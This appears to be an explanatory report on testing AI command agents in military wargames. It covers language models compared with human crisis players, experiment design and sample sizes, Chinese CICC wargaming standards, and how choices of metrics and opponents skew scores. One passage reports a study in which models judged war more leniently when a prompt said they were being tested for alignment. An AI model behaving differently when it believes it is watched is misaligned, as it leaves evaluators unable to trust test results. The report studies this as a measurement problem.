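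A common remedy is to mix the methods. In the wargame agent of *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a language model handles the higher-level strategy, and rule-based functions turn it into plans. The paper describes strategic reasoning in the language models of mid-2025 as being at an early stage. Chinese researchers have also proposed using language models to understand the battlefield. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* translates the abstract of one such paper, which sets out a framework with components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation.

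*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) compared three designs. Fifteen people played a team combat game against a hand-written behaviour tree, a purely learned agent, and a combination in which learned controllers carried out a language model's plans. Nine called the combination the most human-like, five chose the learned agent and one the behaviour tree, though no design's average rating for human-likeness rose above neutral. Over 90 games against each, the combination beat the human teams 26 per cent of the time, the behaviour tree 13 per cent and the learned agent 1 per cent. Because the learned agent seemed more human than the behaviour tree but played far worse, a modeller who picks simulated commanders by their win rate may end up with the less realistic ones.

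### Language models in the commander's chair

If language models made decisions roughly as officers do, they would solve Jia's shortage of generals cheaply. The first large comparison was discouraging. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan in 48 teams, with similar teams simulated by language models. Players could choose among 21 actions over two moves. For 16 of those actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. The newer GPT-4 matched the humans in this sense on 10 actions, and GPT-4o on nine. Telling the models that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did, so describing commanders' personalities may not be enough to make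 them behave differently.

Those models are now old, but more capable models have not reliably behaved more like people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that most of the models it tested outscored people on decision tasks. In a card game where players learn by trial which decks pay, the models adjusted faster than people did and chose more predictably. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found that models can look human on average but become more deterministic as they grow more capable. Better and more predictable choices may be welcome in a decision aid, but a simulated enemy general that makes them lacks the mistakes and variety that a test needs.

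*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students in four crisis simulations, including one over Taiwan and one in the Arctic. Each group played a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from menus of three to six options. In the first round the models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, and Gemini and Claude matched them most closely. In the second round agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Random picking would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

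The fall in agreement is probably less dramatic than it looks. The simulation with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round, so it raised the first-round average but not the second. The students also heard and discussed the first-round results before playing the second. Under the published prompt, the model gives both rounds in a single reply, for every country at once. If the researchers used it as printed, the models had less information than the students. The students' decisions may also differ from those generals would make.

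Simpler games show a similar pattern and leave less room for such doubts. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People usually start generously and give less as they see others holding back. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran the game with language models and had complete results for eleven. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same, and one gave less. The contributions of a simple rule-based program that gives when others give fell from 48 to 7 per cent of its money, much as people's do. So a few well-chosen rules, taken from experiments on humans, can imitate people better than a language model does.

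*Not Yet* (2026) reports that people also beat language models' strategies in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game closer to war. Players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields without seeing the opponent's division, and the larger force wins each battlefield. The models' divisions were plausible but poorly adjusted to what opponents tended to do. The paper concludes that language models are "not reliable substitutes for human subjects".

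A simulated commander's character may also change with the scenario. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won three-quarters of those with a deadline, becoming much more willing to use nuclear weapons as time ran out. A modeller who had watched only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be a cautious leader. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any game. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns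 of human reasoning.

A small change in the prompt can make a simulated commander behave differently. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each to low or high, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top of the prompt. Willingness fell in all 20 models, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3.

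The sentence also changed which factor mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, as the weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. The task was very stylised, with no maps, forces or intelligence. Still, a prompt that mentions an evaluation could make a simulated enemy leader milder than the same model would otherwise be, which is awkward for anyone building a simulated force. Modellers would need to try several wordings and keep the exact prompt with the results. They would also need to record the model version because, as Chupilkin notes, companies can change the models behind their services without notice.

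## Designing the experiments and deciding how many runs are enough

An evaluator with a simulated force can run as many battles as the computers allow and has to decide which ones are worth running. Xue and colleagues treat these runs as counterfactuals, which show how the same events would have gone with a different input. In a test of command software, the main input to change is the commander.

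In a hypothetical test, a brigade must hold a river crossing for 24 hours, and an army wants to know whether a command agent would do this more reliably than the brigade's present planning rules when the enemy jams its radios. This question settles much of the design because it specifies two commanders to compare, an outcome to measure and a condition to test under, which a 'general question about whether the agent is any good would not.

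A factor is anything the experimenters deliberately vary, and its levels are the values they give it. Here the factors might be the commander (agent or rules), the jamming (none, moderate or severe), and the enemy's strength and tactics. The levels should span the conditions the brigade could meet, because a factor that varies too little will seem to have little effect. Chau, Gill and Grieger warn in *Using Combat Simulation and Sensitivity Analysis* that the way a simulation represents tactical decisions can affect the outcome and may be quite uncertain. An evaluator should therefore also vary the decision rules of the simulated enemy and subordinates.

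The planning rules are the baseline for the agent. Holding the crossing in 60 battles out of 100 is a poor result if the rules hold it in 70.

Testers also need to choose the outcome measures before the first run. Holding the crossing is the obvious one, but they would probably want to record losses, delays and forbidden orders as well. If they pick from twenty measures after seeing the results, there is a good chance that at least one will favour the agent by luck.

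### Factorial designs and an infantry company

The simplest plan is to change one factor at a time and hold the rest constant, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Cioppa and colleagues describe an example from an American study of unmanned patrol boats. A longer-range camera made a boat slightly worse at finding enemies at 2 knots but helped considerably at 40 knots. An analyst who had tested the cameras only on slow boats would have advised against buying them.

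Factorial designs vary the factors together. As Telford explains in *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments*, this lets an experimenter estimate the effect of each factor and the combined effect of two or more. A full factorial design runs every combination of levels. It uses runs efficiently because every run contributes to the estimate for every factor.

South Korean researchers used a full factorial design to find out which delays in command matter most to an infantry company. They published the scenario, the settings, the number of runs and the code, which makes their work easier to examine than most of the Chinese experiments. In their simulation, 90 soldiers attack a hill defended by 48. One platoon breaches the obstacles, another assaults and a third gives supporting fire. A company commander and three platoon leaders, all simulated, make the decisions.

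The experiment had seven factors at three levels each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Each combination was run 20 times, for a total of 43,740 battles. The outcome measure was the loss exchange ratio, the number of defenders killed divided by the number of attackers killed. The effects below are standardised, so a value of −0.5 means that raising the factor by one standard deviation lowers the ratio by half a standard deviation.

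| Factor | Levels | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Company commander's time to request mortar fire | 3, 5, 10 minutes | −0.55 |
| Company commander's time to decide | 3, 5, 10 minutes | −0.53 |
| Attackers' chance of hitting | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | +0.37 |
| Platoon leaders' time to decide | 3, 5, 10 minutes | −0.19 |
| Time to breach the obstacles | 2, 4, 6 minutes | −0.09 |
| Company commander's time to issue orders | 1, 3, 5 minutes | 0.00 |
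| Platoon leaders' time to issue orders and report | 1, 3, 5 minutes | 0.00 |

With twenty replications, each level of each factor appears in 14,580 battles. That is enough that a difference of even 0.005 in the loss exchange ratio would almost certainly have shown up, so the two order times make almost no difference in this model.

The design also revealed an interaction, in which slow platoon leaders did more harm when their soldiers shot badly. A moderately trained company whose commander decided in 3 minutes achieved a ratio of 1.02, against 0.83 for a well-trained company whose commander took 10 minutes. The comparison reversed for platoon leaders, with well-trained soldiers under slow leaders achieving 1.03 and moderately trained soldiers under quick leaders 0.89.

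These results depend on the factor levels tested. The longest average time for an order was five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about a jammed headquarters whose orders take half an hour. The defenders also had no commander, and the main check on realism was having experts watch the simulated battles and examine the results.

Open documentation also lets readers find mistakes. The published outline of the firing routine removes an enemy when a random number is higher than the chance of hitting, which would make better marksmen less effective. The results show the opposite, so the error is probably in the write-up, not the program.

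### Covering more conditions with fewer runs

A full factorial design soon becomes impractical as factors are added. Sixteen factors at three levels make about 43 million combinations, before replications. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Researches and Applications of Computational Experiments*, note that physical experiments usually have fewer than ten factors, while computational ones often have many more. Experimenters can instead run a chosen fraction of the combinations, but the usual way of choosing it assumes that factors don't interact, or interact only in simple ways. Cui and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for complex models.

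Space-filling designs instead scatter the runs across the whole range of conditions. A common type is the Latin hypercube. With nine runs, the experimenter divides each factor's range into nine slices and arranges the runs so that each slice contains exactly one run. The nine runs then cover nine strengths of jamming, nine sizes of enemy force and nine levels of visibility, while a full factorial would need 729 runs. Most combinations remain untested, so the experimenter has to estimate their results from the nine runs.

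Cui and colleagues also describe uniform design, which spreads the points as evenly as possible. It allows many levels with very few runs but makes the results harder to analyse.

Cioppa and colleagues used Latin hypercubes to study whether the US Army could cut its infantry squads from 12 soldiers to 9. They tested 16 factors with 65 combinations of settings, running each combination 50 times in each of two fast, simple models. The results helped them choose seven factors to test in JANUS, a slower and more detailed simulation, where they ran 17 combinations ten times each, or 170 battles in total. An evaluator of a command agent could also use simple models to help choose which factors to test in a detailed one.

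The analysis can then show where performance breaks down. Lindquist's study of jammed communications, which Cioppa and colleagues supervised, used more than 50,000 runs. He analysed them with a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the runs at the value that best separates good outcomes from bad. The main split was at a communication range of 75 per cent of the battlefield, and Blue suffered badly below it. Above that range, the next split was at a delay of one minute. An army would learn more from a similar tree for a command agent than from an average win rate, because a commander could see when to stop relying on the agent.

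Some factors do not divide neatly into slices. Jamming strength can take any value, but a brigade has a whole number of bridges, and its commander is either the agent or the rules. In *Research on Hybrid Experimental Scheme Design for Combat Simulation*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) present three ways to combine different types of factor, along with a software tool that they say several simulation projects have used. For the river test, it is easier to run the whole set of conditions twice, once under each commander.

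Experimenters can also work in stages. Kong, Jing and colleagues propose setting a precision target to control the number of runs, then finding the important factors, and then fitting an equation that relates them to combat capability. They use the equation to seek the largest improvement at the lowest cost, and report that the method improved a simulated air defence. Zheng Wang (2017), in *The Evaluation Method for Operation Efficiency of Equipment System*, relies more on computing power and proposes running a model across its whole parameter space, although with dozens of factors even millions of runs would cover only a small part of that space.

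### Parallel experiments on missile defence

The parallel-experiments framework of Cheng and colleagues is the clearest Chinese example of this kind of design applied to a military system of systems. They built an artificial missile defence system out of many agents and ran three sets of experiments on it. The first varied a single factor, the second varied several factors together, and the third changed the position of the defences. They compared the outcomes statistically and found that moving the defences forward made them more effective, and that the altitude of the missile making the second interception was not the key factor.

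These findings are about the artificial system, and the one about altitude is hard to interpret without the levels tested, the number of runs and the size of each effect. Altitude may have had no effect or a smaller effect than other factors, or the chosen altitudes may have been too close together. A catalogue of published models lists a written description, flow charts and mathematics for the model by Cheng and colleagues, but no code. They claim only that the case shows their method is feasible, which is reasonable.

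An evaluator using a framework meant for equipment to judge a command agent would add the commander as a factor and give up control of some other factors. For instance, if the agent is supposed to decide where to place the defences, the evaluator can't fix their position, because that would remove one of the decisions under test.

Dang, Yu and Yang (2024) later combined parallel experiments with digital twins in *Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation*. They used two test scenarios for a satellite to check how far testers can trust the digital model. This study also concerns equipment rather than command.

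### Giving both commanders the same luck

A simulation program generates all its random draws from a starting number called a random seed. Reusing the same seed can reproduce the same weather, breakdowns and misfires. This gives simulated tests an advantage over field trials, and Cui and colleagues even say that a computational experiment contains no truly uncontrollable factors.

Both commanders should fight the same scenarios with the same seeds. Otherwise the agent may do better only because it had easier battles. Sharing seeds also makes real differences easier to detect. Suppose that in 100 pairs of battles, the agent holds the crossing 60 times and the rule-based commander holds it 50 times. If the two sets of battles were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the agent's advantage would run from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the agent might well be no better.

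Now suppose the battles were paired. Both commanders succeeded in 45 pairs and both failed in 35. Only the agent succeeded in 15, and only the rule-based commander in 5. The 80 pairs with matching results mostly reflect how hard the battles were, so the comparison depends on the other 20. The interval narrows to roughly +1 to +19 points. With results matching this often, testers would need about 155 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true ten-point advantage, compared with about 390 battles for each commander if the battles were unrelated.

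Sharing a seed does not guarantee this benefit. If the program takes all its random numbers from a single list, one extra shot by the agent's tanks shifts every later number, and a number that would have decided whether a radio failed may instead decide whether a shell hits. The usual remedy is a separate list for each source of chance, such as the weather, breakdowns and each unit's fire. The seeds, like the scenarios, should be new to the agent's developers.

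### How sure a hundred runs can make an evaluator

The number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Published advice on choosing that number is limited in some areas. In *Logistical challenges in modeling marksmanship outcomes*, Carnes, Biggs and colleagues found little guidance even for simulated duels between marksmen.

Return to the invented agent, which held the crossing in 60 of 100 runs, the number of cases that a Chinese wargaming standard requires. Assume for now that the runs are independent. One good way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

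(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 100, the interval for the agent's true success rate runs from about 50 to 69 per cent. Halving its width takes about four times as many runs, so with 240 successes in 400 runs, the interval would run from about 55 to 65 per cent.

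Testers can also use the results so far to decide when to stop. Zhao and Zhou (2019), in *Optimal Control Methods of Experiment Times in System-of-Systems Combat Computer Simulation*, examine a rule under which the program recalculates the average outcome and its margin of error after each run. Once the margin falls below a chosen share of the average, the program makes at least ten more runs to check that it stays there.

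They tried the rule on artificial random data, aiming to estimate the average to within 5 per cent of its value at 90 per cent confidence. In theory, this takes about 1,080 runs for an outcome that happens half the time, 120 for one that happens 90 per cent of the time, and about 9,740 for one that happens 10 per cent of the time. The rarest outcome needs the most runs because 5 per cent of a small rate is a narrow margin.

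The rule often stopped too early when success was very common or very rare. For a true success rate of 90 per cent, its estimate met the target only 72 per cent of the time, mainly because the first runs can all succeed by chance. The minimum was 15 runs, five plus ten to check, and a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has about a 21 per cent chance (0.9¹⁵) of succeeding in all of them. If it does, the results show no variation, so the calculated margin of error is zero and the program stops and reports a success rate of 100 per cent.

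Zhao and Zhou address this by requiring more initial runs, about 120 for this target, which raised the share of accurate estimates to 94 per cent. A Wilson interval would also have shown the problem, since 15 successes out of 15 give a range of about 80 to 100 per cent.

For outcomes that follow a bell curve, Zhao and Zhou propose stopping early when the mean, the median and an average that excludes extreme values nearly agree. In their most variable case, this cut the average number of runs from 1,156 to 752, and they report that 91 per cent of the estimates still met the target. That is surprisingly high, because only about 83 per cent should meet it if 752 runs were fixed in advance. It would be wise to reproduce the result before relying on it.

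Whatever rule they use, testers must not stop just because the agent is ahead, because even a weak agent is likely to be ahead at some point.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

Even if the agent never shelled its own troops in the same 100 runs, the true chance of its doing so could be nearly 3 per cent per battle. At a rate of 3 per cent, 100 runs would pass without such an incident about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

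If n runs pass without a disaster, the 95 per cent upper limit on the disaster rate is roughly 3/n. A limit of 0.1 per cent therefore requires about 3,000 runs without a disaster, or about 4,700 runs if the plan allows for one. After a disaster, the developers may correct the fault and start again, but the earlier clean runs tested a different version of the agent and don't automatically count towards the new total.

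These limits apply only to battles like the ones in the test. Three thousand clean runs in open country say little about a town.

### Ten battles fought ten times

The calculations so far assume that each run provides entirely new information. This would not hold if the 100 runs consisted of ten scenarios, each run ten times. Different random seeds change the chance events, but all ten runs of a scenario share the same ground, forces and enemy plan. If the agent handles a particular bridge badly, it will probably do so in most of that scenario's runs.

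Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-scenario correlation, which is 0 when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones and 1 when they all end the same way. For m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, this gives 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27, so the 100 runs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval for the 60 per cent success rate widens to about 41 to 76 per cent. Because that includes rates below 50 per cent, the agent might fail more often than it succeeds.

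Further repeats add little, because even a million runs of each scenario could not raise the effective sample size above 10/0.3, or about 33. A hundred different scenarios run once each would give an effective sample size of 100, so new scenarios are usually a better use of computing time than more seeds. They also take more work, because someone has to invent each one and check that it makes sense.

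This penalty applies when the evaluator wants to generalise to scenarios outside the test. If the army cares only about these ten battles, perhaps because they are in its war plans, repeating them does make the answer more precise.

### What repetition leaves untouched

More replications reduce random error, the part of the result that comes from luck, but they do not correct errors in the model. Suppose the real enemy jams radios far better than the simulated one, so that the agent would hold the crossing only 40 per cent of the time. After 100 runs the evaluator reports a range of 50 to 69 per cent, and after 10,000 runs a narrower range of 59 to 61 per cent, but both ranges exclude the true figure.

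Repeating an experiment in a different model can reveal errors that more runs of the same model would miss. Cioppa and colleagues studied squad size in three models and got broadly similar results. In all three, cutting a squad from 12 to 9 made little difference while its armed robotic vehicle survived, but much more once the enemy destroyed it. However, the range of the soldiers' weapons had a significant effect in only two of the models, and extra runs could not have shown which result was right. The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept the scenario as similar as possible across them.

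Comparison with reality offers a better check, but real trials are scarce. Jia, Pan and Cheng (2026), in *Determination method of sample size for digital equipment performance evaluation*, list minimum samples of 6 to 29 live tests for each output of a digital model of a tactical missile. A test range can run that many missile tests. But Champagne and Hill (2005) point out in *Simulation Validation with Historic Outcomes* that real combat tends to happen once, so there is no set of repeated outcomes to compare with the thousands that a simulation produces.

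## Scoring a command agent against simulated and human opponents

After the scenarios are chosen, scoring a command agent requires connecting it to the simulation, deciding what to measure and choosing its opponent. The choice of opponent can change the score as much as the agent's skill does, but Chinese standards for wargaming software contain little guidance on it.

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, issued two such standards on 27 November 2025. *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (T/CICC 31006, 2025) sets out how an agent connects to a game. *Technical requirements for algorithms and models of intelligent wargaming systems* (T/CICC 31007, 2025) covers building and testing agents. The Institute of Automation, whose Prophet beat human teams in 2017, led the drafting of 31006, and Nankai University's college of artificial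 intelligence led that of 31007.

The stated scope of both standards is defence education, emergency response and commercial gaming, and neither is a procedure for accepting command software into the PLA. Their contents are more military than that scope suggests. 31007 cites three Chinese military standards for software, its appendices list data on submarines and weapon stocks, and one of its measures counts breaches of the law of war. The National University of Defense Technology's test and training base helped draft both standards. A military laboratory could easily use them, but there is no known public record of one using them to approve an agent for service.

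### Connecting an agent to the game

At each step of a game under 31006, the simulation sends the agent its view of the situation, the agent replies with a list of orders, and the simulation applies the rules and works out the result. In the river-crossing test, an agent might receive a report that scouts have found tanks on the far bank, order a company to the bridge, and at a later step receive a report that the company has arrived with two vehicles missing. The orders CICC suggests include moving, shooting, boarding vehicles, jamming and laying mines.

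Games can run in two modes, and the same agent may score differently in each. In training mode, the agents and the simulation run in a single program. Each agent decides in turn and the battle waits until all have finished, so an agent can take a minute to decide without penalty. In network mode, the agents and any human players connect to a server that controls the pace. A language model that needs 40 seconds to answer could do well in training mode but give every order too late on the network. The server also sends each side only its own view of the battle, which makes network mode the safer choice for games whose results count.

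The agent's developers write the three basic functions through which the game controls it. "Setup" gives the agent its scenario and side, "step" gets its orders, and "reset" clears its memory after a game. A tester should check that the reset works, because if an agent remembers from one game that the enemy came by the northern road, its later wins will be partly due to that memory.

Language models need an adapter, because they read and write text while the simulation works with structured data. The adapter gives the model a written description of the situation and a simplified picture. The model might output that the second company should hold the north end of the bridge, and the adapter turns this into an order with a unit, an action, a target and any details such as speed. If the adapter picks the wrong end of the bridge, the model loses points for a decision it did not make. The adapter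 can also inflate the model's score by dropping an order it cannot interpret, so testers should keep the model's original text alongside the order that reached the simulation.

CICC requires a replay record with the starting situation, every participant's orders, the simulation's rulings, the changes in each unit and the final result, all with exact times. Replay software must reproduce the same sequence of states. If the agent lost the crossing in 40 games, a tester could then find out whether it usually lost because it moved its reserve too late. However, the interface makes the random seed and rules version optional, so a tester who wants two commanders to face the same luck has to set the seed. The tester should also record the rules version, because a rule change could alter the result.

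### From simulated battles to human players

The first of four stages in testing under 31007 is to build the scenarios. CICC suggests urban fighting, air attack and defence, joint operations at sea and in the air, electronic warfare, and strained supply lines, and testers can add their own. For each intensity of fighting, they generate more than 100 test cases, which should cover typical "decision boundaries", situations close to the point where the right decision changes. For example, a brigade should probably hold its bridge against one battalion and withdraw from five, so the informative cases lie in between. The army would learn much less from a hundred cases that differ only slightly than from a hundred varied ones, for the reasons given in the discussion of repeated scenarios.

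Next, the agent plays these cases in simulation, starting with ordinary battles. Testers then add fog of war (missing or uncertain information about the enemy) and lost messages, and watch whether the agent slows down or changes its plans erratically. Finally, they combine problems, such as jamming and a broken supply line, until the agent fails. This last step is valuable because it shows how much disruption the agent can handle, as well as how often it wins. Two agents might both win 60 per cent of ordinary battles, even though one fails when it loses a tenth of its messages and the other copes with losing half.

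Games with people come third, again starting with simple ones. Under the standard, experienced players test the agent's decisions in real games, and testers observe how human decisions and the machine's advice interact. The second test matters for a decision aid, whereas an agent that will command alone needs people mainly as opponents. Military experts also score the agent's decisions at key moments, once for compliance with the rules and once for originality.

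In the last stage, testers run the same scenarios with a traditional rule-based program, a standard learning algorithm and human experts, and compare the results. They also remove parts of the agent one at a time. Suppose an agent uses a language model to plan and a set of rules to carry out the plans. If it wins just as often when a simple fixed plan replaces the language model, the model does not help it win in these scenarios.

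The CICC standard requires an agent to reach a "predetermined" win rate over enough games for the result to be statistically significant, but it does not specify the rate or who should set it. It also calls for separate response-time limits for tactical, operational and strategic software, but gives no numbers. Two laboratories could therefore follow the standard while one requires agents to win 55 per cent of their games and the other requires 95 per cent. A universal pass mark would not help much, because developers could meet it by choosing weaker opponents. The army that intends to use the agent should set the pass mark for named opponents before testing starts.

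### What the measures capture

31007 lists more than a dozen measures. The ones that matter most for a command agent are below.

| Measure | How testers calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate and task completion | Share of games won, and of tasks completed | Both depend on the opponent and on the rules for winning |
| Tactical soundness | Expert scores from 0 to 10, and a count of rule violations, such as breaches of the law of war | Experts may disagree about what a 7 means |
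| Robustness | Fall in a key result, such as the share of key points captured, when testers add disruption | A poor agent has little to lose |
| Performance in new settings | Variance of the key result across scenarios | An agent that fails everywhere is perfectly consistent |
| Tolerance of faults | The point at which accumulating faults cause a failure from which the agent cannot recover | The order in which faults occur may matter |
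| Safety | Share of decisions that break set limits, such as a ban on certain targets | Many harmless orders can hide one terrible one |

Measuring robustness by the drop in performance under jamming can favour a weak agent. Suppose one agent captures 90 per cent of key points with full information and 70 per cent under jamming, while another captures 30 and 28 per cent. The second looks ten times as robust because it loses 2 percentage points instead of 20, although the first does better in both conditions. Testers can avoid this by reporting both results instead of the difference. Variance across terrains has the same flaw. An agent that wins only a tenth of its battles in each of cities, jungles and deserts has a variance of zero, which is the best possible score.

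The safety measure divides the number of violations by the number of decisions. One strike on a hospital among 1,000 orders is a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the agent also issues 9,000 pointless orders to shift a truck a few metres, the rate falls to 0.01 per cent, even though the strike still happened. Counting violations per battle and listing the serious ones separately would be better. Under the standard, the interface stops dangerous orders, so the count should also include those it blocks.

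Experts can catch foolish plans that happened to succeed, but CICC does not specify how many experts should score each decision or whether they should know that a machine made it. An officer who distrusts computers may give the same plan a 7 when he thinks a colleague wrote it and a 4 when he knows that software did. Hiding the source, using several experts and showing them examples of plans that deserve a 3 and an 8 would make the scores more reliable. Evaluators should also report compliance and originality separately. A plan to abandon the bridge and trap the enemy beyond it might score 3 for compliance and 9 for originality, and an average of 6 would make it look unremarkable.

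Even a win depends on how someone chose to value the results. The player's screen in 31006 shows points for captured positions, surviving units and combat, and a total. An agent that takes a bridge worth 80 points and loses three companies worth 20 each comes out 20 points ahead. If each company is worth 30 points, the same battle leaves it 10 points behind. Testers should therefore check whether the ranking of two agents stays the same when the point values are changed by a reasonable amount.

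### Grades for unmanned systems

Two months earlier, CICC had published numerical thresholds in its standards for groups of drones, unmanned vehicles and unmanned boats. These would be relevant to a system like the one Li and colleagues propose, which commands unmanned forces. T/CICC 02007, the part of *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) that covers effectiveness, combines many measures into a total score between 0 and 1. A system below 0.35 has "simple intelligence", one between 0.35 and 0.75 has "group collaboration", and one above 0.75 has "swarm intelligence". The standard also gives 0.8 as an example of the minimum share of threats that a system should judge correctly before anyone uses it in combat.

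Its measures of decision-making are fairly concrete. They include the share of a mission's requirements that the system's plan covers, the share of task conflicts the system resolves, the time it takes to replan after something goes wrong, and the share of sudden events after which it still completes its mission.

The total is harder to interpret, because the weights depend partly on which systems are in the comparison. Experts rank the measures by importance, and a formula then gives extra weight to an important measure if the systems differ a lot on it. In a simplified case with two measures, a system scores 0.9 on the more important one and 0.5 on the other. With equal weights, its total is 0.70, which counts as "group collaboration". If testers add a few systems that do very badly on the more important measure, its weight might rise to three times that of the other. The same system would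 then score 0.80, which counts as "swarm intelligence". An army that wants to track one system over several years should fix the weights at the start.

T/CICC 02008, a companion part on verification testing, requires these systems to be tested first in simulation, then with real hardware connected to a simulation, and finally in trials with real vehicles. CICC requires a review before each move to the next stage but sets no score for passing it. The tests must cover message delays from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds, loss of satellite signals, and failed units. In the decision-making tests, testers change the mission or disable equipment partway through and record how the system replans. This sequence goes further than 31007, which ends with games and comparisons, but a drone that replans well on a test range has not yet been tested against an enemy trying to destroy it.

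### Rating the simulated enemy

A win rate means little without some idea of how good the opponent was. In *Method for Testing and Evaluating Intelligence Level of Virtual Forces*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this for virtual forces. They place the forces in changing battles designed to provoke intelligent behaviour, record what they do, and rate them on a nine-level scale.

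The rating uses four groups of measures, called "4M". One covers how well the forces complete their tasks. The others cover the effectiveness, adaptability and efficiency of their "cognition", which presumably means how well they understand a situation, how they adjust when it changes, and how much time or effort this takes. A company that takes a hill by charging straight at it might score well on the task and badly on the other three.

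Liu and colleagues also compare three ways of running the test and apply the method in a case study. In the abstract, they name neither the three ways nor the level that any force reached, so the case illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that the levels are meaningful. It would be useful to check whether level-six forces usually beat level-four forces with the same equipment, and whether separate teams of testers give the same forces the same level.

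The method rates actors inside simulations, so a high rating would not qualify a command agent for use in a real headquarters. The method could still make an agent's score easier to interpret. Separate win rates of 80 per cent against level-three forces and 45 per cent against level-six forces are more informative than an overall rate of 62.5 per cent. But a higher level does not make an enemy more realistic. If the real opponent has slow and rigid commanders, a faithful copy of its army might deserve a low rating.

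### How the choice of opponents changes the score

Two opponents of equal skill can still fight in very different ways. Suppose that agent A beats opponent B, which attacks head-on, 70 per cent of the time. It loses 70 per cent of its battles to opponent C, which avoids battle and raids supply lines. A's score against a pool of opponents is its win rate against each one, weighted by how often it meets that opponent:

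score = (share of B) × 0.7 + (share of C) × 0.3

If agent A scores 70 per cent against opponent B and 30 per cent against opponent C, its overall score depends on how often it plays each. With 80 per cent of the games against B, A scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 per cent. With 80 per cent against C, it scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38 per cent. Both scores are correct for the same agent, and playing more games with each mix of opponents would measure them more precisely but would not remove the difference.

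The pool can also change which agent scores best. Agent D does worse than A against head-on attacks, but it wins half its games against either opponent, so it scores 50 per cent whatever the mixture. A scores higher than D in the first pool and lower in the second. A developer who knows both results can choose the pool that favours their agent without falsifying anything.

One answer is to set the shares by how the real enemy is likely to fight. This is reasonable if the enemy's doctrine and equipment leave it few options. But an enemy that learns how A behaves will raid supply lines in every battle instead of attacking head-on, and A will then win only 30 per cent of the time. For an agent that may face a capable opponent, the lowest score in the pool matters more than the average, and testers should publish the win rate against each opponent.

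The pool may also lack the opponent that the agent would do worst against. Testers can look for it by freezing the agent and training a new program solely to beat it. Researchers did this in the early 2020s to KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The new program won most of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the new program. An army would want to find out before its enemy does whether a similarly weak program can beat its command agent.

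Developers should not have access to the opponents used for scoring, because an agent can learn a familiar opponent's habits. Varying the enemy's route at random makes this harder, but the enemy still does not react to what the agent does. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an air-defence study in which a learning program won more often than human experts. The program's opponents used either fixed or random attack routes and formations, so the result does not show how it would do against a pilot who noticed a gap in the defences and came back through it.

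### People as opponents and as yardsticks

People can either play against the agent or command its side in its place, which gives testers a baseline for comparison. Readers can easily confuse these two roles in the work by Goecks and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. They adapted the computer game StarCraft II to represent a brigade-sized attack, in which a Blue force had to cross a dry riverbed, defeat a Red force and take certain ground. Their agent earned 10 points for crossing and 10 for each Red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating and 10 for each Blue unit destroyed. It trained in 8,000 simulated battles against the game's built-in opponent.

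They then tested the trained agent in 100 battles. For comparison, a human player commanded Blue in 10 battles against the built-in opponent. The agent scored slightly better than the human and lost fewer units. The human never fought the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could have outwitted it. Ten battles by one player are also weak evidence about human commanders.

In a more realistic military simulator, Goecks and colleagues compared a second agent with a commander that followed rules written by military experts. The agent cut Blue's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. It did this by sending only its most powerful armoured and infantry units into battle and keeping the vulnerable ones away. But the agent had practised this mission in 212,000 battles, while the rules came from general doctrine. A fairer comparison would have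 given both commanders a mission neither had seen.

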